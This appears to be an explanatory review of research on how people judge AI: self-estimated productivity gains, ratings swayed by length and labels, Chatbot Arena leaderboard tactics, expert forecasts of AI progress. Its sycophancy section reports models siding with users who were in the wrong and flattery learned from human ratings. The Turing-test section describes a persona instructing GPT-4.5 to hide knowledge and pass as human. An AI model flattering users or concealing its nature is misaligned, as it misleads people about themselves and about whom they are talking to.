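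METR (2026) found signs of this among its own staff. It collected 5,305 transcripts from seven people who used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time its staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13. For one person whose work METR examined more closely, tasks they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

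Several staff members also estimated their own time savings, and all their estimates were lower than the calculated figures. The calculated figures were probably too high, so the staff did not necessarily underestimate their savings. When METR compared the AI model's time estimates with 34 human ones, the model's were usually longer.

### Reasons to doubt the survey's answers

METR considers the survey's average value estimates plausible but suspects that people would give lower ones if they thought about the question longer. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. For two of them, it could see public examples of the work and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In another case, AI agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought they had increased the quantity of work more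 than its value.

The answers also depended on how METR asked the question. One version asked how many months last month's work would have taken without AI, and another asked what fraction of its value the person could have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but respondents' answers were noticeably inconsistent. This suggests that many people don't have a settled estimate and work one out when asked.

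METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR thinks this may be because the employees knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates, but they could also have overcorrected or done work that benefits less from AI.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. No one measured the value of their work with and without AI. The only study METR knew of that had compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure was its own 2025 trial. It is therefore unknown whether programmers who use current agents still overestimate their gains by anything like 39 points.

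### Simple tasks and expected savings

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent evidence of misjudgement on much smaller tasks, from three studies with a total of 2,691 participants. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and summarising a short passage, and none took more than about five minutes. Participants with access to AI used a chat window running GPT-4o.

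In the main study, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take with and without AI. A separate sample of 1,001 people, randomly assigned to work alone or with AI, did the tasks with a hidden timer running.

| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time quite accurately, so nearly all of their error came from expecting AI to be faster than it was. The 7.5-second saving was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI increased the average time from 60.2 to 70.2 seconds.

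This is a *between-subjects* design, which compares different groups of people instead of the same people under different conditions. Yu and colleagues chose it because someone who has just read a task and predicted how long it will take may do it faster, and may also try to match the prediction. However, 307 people were in both samples. Because the design compares only group averages, it doesn't show how many individuals would have misjudged their own time. People making predictions may also have imagined a more convenient tool than the chat window in the study.

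Another of the three studies let participants choose whether to use AI. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted that they would use it on 33%. On the easier tasks, they used it 38% of the time, compared with a predicted 20%. Again, using AI did not clearly save time.

Practice using AI didn't correct the error. In the remaining study, some participants did two tasks with AI and others did them alone, and then everyone did two easy tasks with the option of using AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Both groups generally agreed, correctly, that the tasks were faster to do without AI, but those who had started with AI were less likely to agree.

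By contrast, beginners with access to AI in the biology trial became less convinced over several weeks that it was helping. The results may differ because failed laboratory work is easier to notice than a loss of ten seconds. Yu and colleagues' participants also had only a few minutes to learn from experience.

These results apply to short tasks for which people have to write a prompt and read the reply. Participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds prompting, which is a long time when the whole task takes a minute but trivial when it takes a day. They were also paid online volunteers with little at stake. Many people use AI for arithmetic and spelling, but the study is weak evidence about whether a programmer can judge the value of an agent that works for several hours.

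### Rating answers produced with AI's help

People have to judge whether AI improved their work as well as whether it saved them time. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and then asked how many they thought they had solved. In the second of two studies, 245 people had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem and 207 worked alone. The researchers promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

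| | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without ChatGPT | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Difference | 3.5 | 3.6 | |

People overestimated their scores by nearly four problems whether or not they used ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised actual scores by 3.6 and estimated scores by 3.5, so on average people's estimates reflected the size of the benefit almost perfectly, even though the estimated scores were far too high. Aalto University's article on the study, the published version of which appeared in October 2025, calls ChatGPT users' overestimates concerning. That concern is fair, but the study gives little reason to think that ChatGPT made the raw overestimate larger.

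However, ChatGPT may have made mistakes easier to miss. People using it got 6.7 problems wrong on average but thought they had got 2.9 wrong, so they underestimated their mistakes by 57%, compared with 38% for people working alone. In the first study, people were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, with average ratings of 77 and 82 out of 100. Those who said they knew more about how AI works overestimated their scores slightly more.

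The first study also asked people what they would have scored without AI. Their average guess was 11.6 problems, and they estimated that they had scored 16.5 with AI, which implies a benefit of 4.9. They actually averaged 13.0 with AI, and people in an earlier study averaged about 9.5 on the same problems without it, so the true benefit was probably closer to 3.5. Asking people to imagine working without AI therefore produced a larger error than comparing the estimates of separate groups.

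Much of the overestimation in the first study seems to have come from overrating ChatGPT itself. Participants thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.7. About 59% described relying heavily on it, often by copying in the question and accepting the answer. People who work this way can't judge their own answers any better than they can judge ChatGPT's.

*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of up to 80.8 percentage points between how often people thought AI-assisted solutions were correct and how often they actually were. The pilot study had only 23 participants, so the size of that gap is unreliable.

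### When developers are faster but the company isn't

Even an accurate self-estimate may not match what an employer sees. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million records of work at 718 companies, including code changes and calendar events. Companies adopted AI coding tools at different times, so they could compare changes at companies that had adopted the tools with changes at companies that hadn't yet. The tools led developers to write much more code, but the amount of software released rose by less, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* summarises.

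With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which other developers check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to more requests for revisions. Suppose a team writes 40 changes a week and has time to review 50. If AI lets it write 80, its coding output doubles, but the company can release only 50 changes, a gain of 25%. If each review also takes longer, the gain is smaller. A developer who reports doubling their output and a manager who sees a modest improvement could both be right.

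Figures from the software analytics company Faros AI show a similar pattern. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Faros followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review times and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output.

Some companies may benefit much more. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that if a line of code was worth as much as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

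METR also estimated that Anthropic as a whole was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Still, a company that builds AI may be able to reorganise its work around AI sooner than most companies in Chen and Stratton's study.

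### Where the misjudgement comes from

People may overestimate how much time AI saves them because they mistake less effort for less time. In Yu and colleagues' main study, AI lowered the effort people reported from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale but barely changed how long they took. Some developers in METR's first trial also said that working with AI felt easier, although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. This was a reasonable choice if they valued the reduced effort even when the work took longer, as they may have.

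But neither study tested whether feeling less effort caused people to misjudge the time. The developers were slightly more optimistic before they started than afterwards, and the people who made predictions in Yu and colleagues' study hadn't yet done the tasks. The feeling of working with AI can't explain those forecasts unless people remembered it from earlier use.

People may also not count the time they spend waiting for AI. In METR's first trial, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% reviewing and correcting its output. A developer who forgot both would remember a 119-minute task as taking about 104 minutes, which is still longer than the 100 minutes it would have taken without AI and far from the 80 they believed. Waiting could matter more now that agents work for longer, but people also use that time for other tasks, so counting all of it would overstate the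 time AI takes up.

Changes in which tasks people choose probably explain some of the large speedups reported in surveys. They explain much less of the error in METR's first trial, because developers described their tasks before learning whether they would be randomly assigned to use AI on them. The developers could still have done more than a task required when AI made it easy, and they wrote 47% more code relative to their forecasts when they could use AI. That difference may have been due to chance. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed down less than the others.

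The best explanation for the first trial's result is that the developers expected AI to save time and saw little to change their minds. After many hours of work, their average estimate of the saving had fallen only from 24% to 20%. A developer who spends two hours on a task with AI never finds out that it would have taken an hour and 41 minutes without it. If METR's staff gave lower estimates because they had heard about this result, learning about other people's errors may do more to correct self-estimates than further experience with AI.

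## Do people judge AI output by its quality or by its style and label?

People often have to decide whether to believe an AI system's answer without knowing the correct one. They may go by how long it is, how confident it sounds, or who supposedly wrote it. These cues can change people's judgements even when the content stays the same. This also matters for measured capability, because some well-known rankings of AI models are based entirely on people's votes.

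### How confident readers are and how confident the model is

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. Researchers can treat this probability as the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They showed 122 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models, released between 2022 and 2024, were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini, which gave short answers to trivia questions.

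*Calibration* is the match between how confident someone is and how often they turn out to be right. To measure it, the researchers sorted the ratings into bands by confidence and compared each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of ratings in band b, and N is the total number of ratings. Suppose a reader gives 10 answers a 50% chance of being right, and five are right. The reader gives another 30 answers a 90% chance, and 18 (60%) are right. The first band adds no error and the second is off by 30 percentage points, so the calibration error is 30/40 × 30 = 22.5 percentage points.

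The *calibration gap* is the difference between the readers' error and the error in the model's own confidence. The readers' error was much larger than the model's for all three models. With GPT-3.5 it was about 29 points, mostly because readers overestimated how accurate its answers were.

The *discrimination gap* concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

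| Model | The model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing, and those who thought they knew a subject well did not do clearly better than the others.

The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. The researchers chose many questions that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. Someone who expected it to do as well as on ordinary questions would have been too confident. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the discrimination gap, which depends on how people ranked the answers and not on how many were right.

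### Longer explanations and honest wording

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, in which the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. The researchers chose this wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. The median length of the long explanations was between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words.

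People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People were less confident in an answer when the model wrote that it wasn't sure. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, both gaps were narrower for all three models. This simulates a system with wording that better matches its confidence, but the researchers didn't test one in a new trial.

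People got better at judging the model's answers, but this didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to correct it. Honest wording would probably help more when people can look up the answer, because they would know which answers to check.

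Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use "Epistemia" to mean a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluating whether a claim is true. The effect of length fits this description, but people's sensible response to "not sure" suggests that they do evaluate answers when the text gives them useful information. The paper also argues that adding search and other tools makes models more convincing rather than more knowledgeable. If correct answers count as evidence of knowledge, GeneGPT is a counterexample, because access to databases greatly raised its score on genomics questions.

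### The same text with a different label

Researchers can test whether people hold AI authorship against a text by showing everyone the same text and changing only what they say about its author. Porter and Machery did this with poetry in 2024. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of ten famous poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and kept the first five it wrote for each. In one experiment, 696 people rated ten poems, five by the poets and five by ChatGPT, on a seven-point scale. The researchers told some people that a human had written all ten, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing about the authorship.

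People who were told that AI wrote the poems rated their overall quality 0.81 points lower than people who were told that a human did. But ChatGPT's poems scored 1.05 points higher than the human poets' poems. If the two effects add up, a ChatGPT poem labeled as AI-written would still score about a quarter of a point higher than a human poem labeled as human-written.

The label has had smaller effects on other kinds of text. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested two short stories written by Claude. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* covers medical answers, and *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* covers factual writing. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary, to make studies with different scales easier to compare.

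| What people rated | Comparison | How much lower with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Poems, overall quality | Human label | 0.51 |
| Medical advice, reliability | Human label | 0.28 |
| Medical advice, empathy | Human label | 0.27 |
| Short stories, average of four ratings | Human label | 0.14 (may be chance) |
| Factual texts, trustworthiness | No label | 0.14 (may be chance) |

The study of short stories included only 254 people, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The label did change how long people thought the story had taken to write, typically 148 minutes when the label named a human author and 6 minutes when it named Claude. People who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more, though enjoying it may have led them to assume it had taken longer.

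People rated medical advice as less reliable when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label didn't change how easy they found it to understand. This may be because readers can see whether advice is clear but usually can't check whether it is right, so they have more reason to consider its source. Whether AI deserved the lower rating depends on how accurate its advice is compared with a human's. Advice labeled as from a human working with AI got much the same ratings as advice labeled as from AI alone, so a doctor who openly uses AI might lose some of a patient's trust even if it improves the advice.

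People seem to care less about the label when they mainly want information. *Man vs. machine* reports that participants in eleven countries didn't distrust AI-written research blog posts when they knew AI had written them. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read policy messages. The messages changed their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labeling the author as AI or a human expert made no difference, although most people believed the label.

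The effect on factual texts may be small partly because the comparison was with unlabelled text, and readers may suspect AI when no author is named. In Todasco and Cesare's study, the unlabelled stories had the lowest average rating, although that difference may also have been due to chance.

### When the author is part of the message

*AI can help people feel heard* (2024) reports that AI-written messages of sympathy made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises that experiment and says that people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate.

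*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the other participants did, but gave lower ratings if they suspected that AI had helped the supposed human.

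The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feelings and care. People who think AI has no feelings could reasonably object to such a reply, because they would consider "I feel your pain" false when it comes from a machine rather than a human. A lower rating under the AI label therefore doesn't necessarily mean they misjudged the writing.

### Guessing who made it

When a work has no label saying who made it, people more often guess that it was made by a human if they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant was right 60% of the time. Participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was similar for favourites made by humans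 and by AI.

The pattern also appeared among people who disliked AI art. Those with the most negative opinions chose an AI-made favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those with the most positive opinions. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made.

People may enjoy a work more because they believe a human made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a human did. The picture test can't separate these explanations, because people named their favourite after making all their guesses. In Porter and Machery's experiment, people who weren't told who wrote the poems rated each one before guessing. Chen and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found that each extra point in a poem's quality rating went with an 11.5-point higher chance of judging it human-made. This result fits the second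 explanation better, though a reader could have suspected AI before giving a rating.

Either process could lower people's opinion of AI's abilities. If people assume that humans made the work they like and AI made the work they dislike, they will underrate AI even if they judge each work fairly. The test ran on a widely read blog in 2024, and its participants may not be typical of the public.

### Blind preference and measured quality

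Readers' preference for ChatGPT's poems doesn't show that the poems were better. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, argues that they contained almost no original thoughts or phrases and followed a few simple patterns. He proposed attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line verses with an AABB or ABAB rhyme scheme. This rule correctly classified about 88% of ChatGPT's poems and 88% of the poets'.

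In Porter and Machery's other experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell ChatGPT's poems from those of human poets and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Davis had an advantage because he wrote his rule after seeing the poems, but the rule also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human poetry. So the poems did differ in visible ways, but readers didn't know which differences mattered. They seem to have been slightly more likely to think a person wrote a poem when every line rhymed, although 89% of ChatGPT's poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the poets'.

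Davis agrees with Porter and Machery that people probably preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Davis also suggests that poets with wider appeal, such as Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost, might have done better against ChatGPT.

Great human poets can also get poor blind ratings. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, in which students commented on thirteen poems without knowing who wrote them. They praised minor verse and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne.

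Hiding the author removes prejudice about who made a work, but people can still prefer a work because it is simpler or more familiar. To measure quality, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on which work people like. Automatic tests provide an imperfect standard for software. Davis thinks researchers could devise measures of a poem's richness and depth, but he didn't score these poems that way. The experiments therefore measure the poems' popularity with casual readers and don't establish how good the poems are.

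### How votes become a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, uses blind preference to rank AI models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. On the Elo scale, which is familiar from chess, a difference in ratings corresponds to a win probability:

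P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If model A is rated 1,300 and model B 1,200, A's chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, so it would lose more than a third of the votes.

The formula doesn't measure how often either model is correct. Voters who can't check the facts may use length as a guide, as Steyvers and colleagues' readers did. If two equally rated models differ only in presentation, and the one with longer or better-formatted replies wins 55% of the votes, it will end up 35 points ahead.

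In 2024, the Arena's organisers began adjusting its ratings for style by estimating how much length and formatting affect votes and removing that effect. But a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains more useful information, and the adjustment could also remove some of the advantage it earned from that information.

### Private tests and Llama 4

Companies can also improve their leaderboard position by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data from 2 million Arena votes and found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

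To see how much luck could matter, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance can easily explain the difference. Private testing therefore helps a company, which can test several models and keep the luckiest score. With 95% margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score on average about 20 points above its true rating.

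The advantage can be larger when the versions differ. Two versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gain may be real, because testing also helps a company find the version that voters like best. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their figures conflict. They give a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

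The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in the Arena in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version to the public. Voters could have judged the experimental version accurately and still given developers the wrong idea of the model they could download.

Companies can also train a model to win votes. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely follows the Arena's rankings rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training had limited benefits for other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which gave them more material for this kind of training, though the study doesn't show how they used it.

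Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their data end in April 2025, so the data can't show how fair the Arena is now.

### Flattery

People also tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Researchers call an AI model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of cases.

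The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an AI reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
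|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In two experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

If the forum's verdicts were sound, these higher ratings look like a mistake in the imagined conflicts. The real conflicts are harder to judge because nobody had established who was in the wrong, and some of the people the chatbot supported may have deserved it. But the chatbot was designed to support whoever was using it, so its support was poor evidence that they were right.

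Companies can make the problem worse by training their models on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the same process may favour long, confident explanations.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. A user who preferred the flattering version might have reported that GPT-4o had improved, even if its answers were no more accurate.

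### What passing as human measures

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass as human in a written conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each participant chatted with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The study tested three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. If participants couldn't tell the AI from the human, they would pick the AI as the human about half the time.

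| System | How often people took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions for GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, wrote very short messages and didn't know much about the world, and to hide some of its knowledge. GPT-4.5's success rate was twice as high with these instructions, although its underlying abilities were the same.

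In a Turing test experiment, judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and more often made small talk. When they decided that someone was human because the person lacked knowledge, they were right more often than when they gave most other reasons. A machine that answered every question correctly could therefore fail the test.

ELIZA's score also shows why passing as human is a poor measure of intelligence. ELIZA and GPT-4o had similar scores on this test, but GPT-4o can do many things that ELIZA can't. Although people have long attributed humanlike qualities to simple programs (the *ELIZA effect*), many of the judges who chose ELIZA did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, not because they found it intelligent.

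The Turing test measures whether a system can take a person's place in a short conversation without being noticed, which matters for fraud and for some jobs. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain GPT-4.5's success, because in every game it had to seem more human than a real person. That is a fair point about imitation, but the result still doesn't measure reasoning or accuracy. A five-minute conversation is also weak evidence of whether the system could keep up the imitation for weeks.

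### When preference is part of quality

Style can be a good reason to prefer one output over another. People read poems partly for pleasure, so a poem they enjoy has succeeded in at least one way. Davis thinks the human poems are far better, but he accepts that preferring a cheerful, shallow one may be perfectly reasonable. A clear layout can also make an answer more useful even if it adds no information. For tasks like these, votes measure enjoyment and clarity, which a test of factual accuracy would miss.

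This defence is weaker when people want a correct answer. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were trying to judge whether answers were correct, and the length of the explanations misled them. Few people would still prefer a long explanation after learning that its answer was wrong.

Advice is a mixed case, because people want to feel supported but may also want to solve their problem. Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings right after people read the advice or finished the conversation. Someone pleased to hear they had done nothing wrong in a conflict with a friend might rate the advice lower a month later if the friendship had ended.

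*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes people who rate AI's empathetic replies above human ones but still choose to hear from a human. Researchers who accept preference as a measure of quality therefore have to decide whether to count the ratings or the choices.

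## How well have experts judged AI progress?

AI experts generally expect faster progress than the public does. Many forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked against what happened, and the results give some idea of which group understood AI better.

### How to score a forecast

Someone who says "AI is overhyped" can always explain later that they meant something else. A good forecast leaves less room for this, because it names an event, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. If the forecaster also gives a probability, researchers often use the *Brier score*:

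Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Forecasts like these can be graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event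 happens. The superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

A single bad score is weak evidence of poor judgment, since events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 times. Over many questions, though, forecasters can expect their best average Brier score by stating the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 by saying 10% (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01). Saying 0% to sound more certain would raise the expected score to 0.10, which is worse.

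A forecast's accuracy depends on how well the forecaster judges both AI's current ability and its speed of progress, so someone who knew exactly what AI could do in 2022 could still have been badly wrong about 2025.

### The early record

The first famous predictions were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years.

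Later experts mostly chose more distant dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a historical tendency to place artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, about 15 to 25 years in the future. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047, 24 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel of experts in spring 2026 and got a median of 2050, also 24 years away. The surveys defined the milestone differently, so the match may be a coincidence. But if experts were tracking progress, the gap would probably have shrunk over three years in which AI improved so much.

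Experts have done better with narrower questions. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. The blog Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. These findings are compatible because the 2016 list also included tasks such as folding laundry, which AI still hadn't mastered. Experts who predict language milestones too late and robotics milestones too early can look accurate on average.

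### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd looked back at 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

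| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
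| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Todd's forecast of 32% was higher than most people's, but it was already 62 points too low with three months of the year left. He had not expected AI to reach 97% until 2030. The "length" in the third row is the time a human expert would need for the task, which METR calls the time horizon.

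Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, it's tempting to add two points every six months and expect 10% after another year and a half. If the score keeps doubling instead, it will reach 32%. (The doubling has to stop eventually, because no score can exceed 100%.)

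Experts' forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

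Not all of Todd's forecasts were too low. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may turn out to be too high. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there haven't been any.

### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's results support much of what Todd says. In its 2022 tournament, forecasters also predicted scores on three AI benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave the four outcomes, including the olympiad, an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

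Experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters because people who specialise in a technology tend to expect a lot from it, rather than because they understood AI better. That tendency would help their forecasts when progress is fast and hurt them when it is slow. Climate experts in the same tournament also expected more technological progress than superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions that had come due, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

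Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the formula either.

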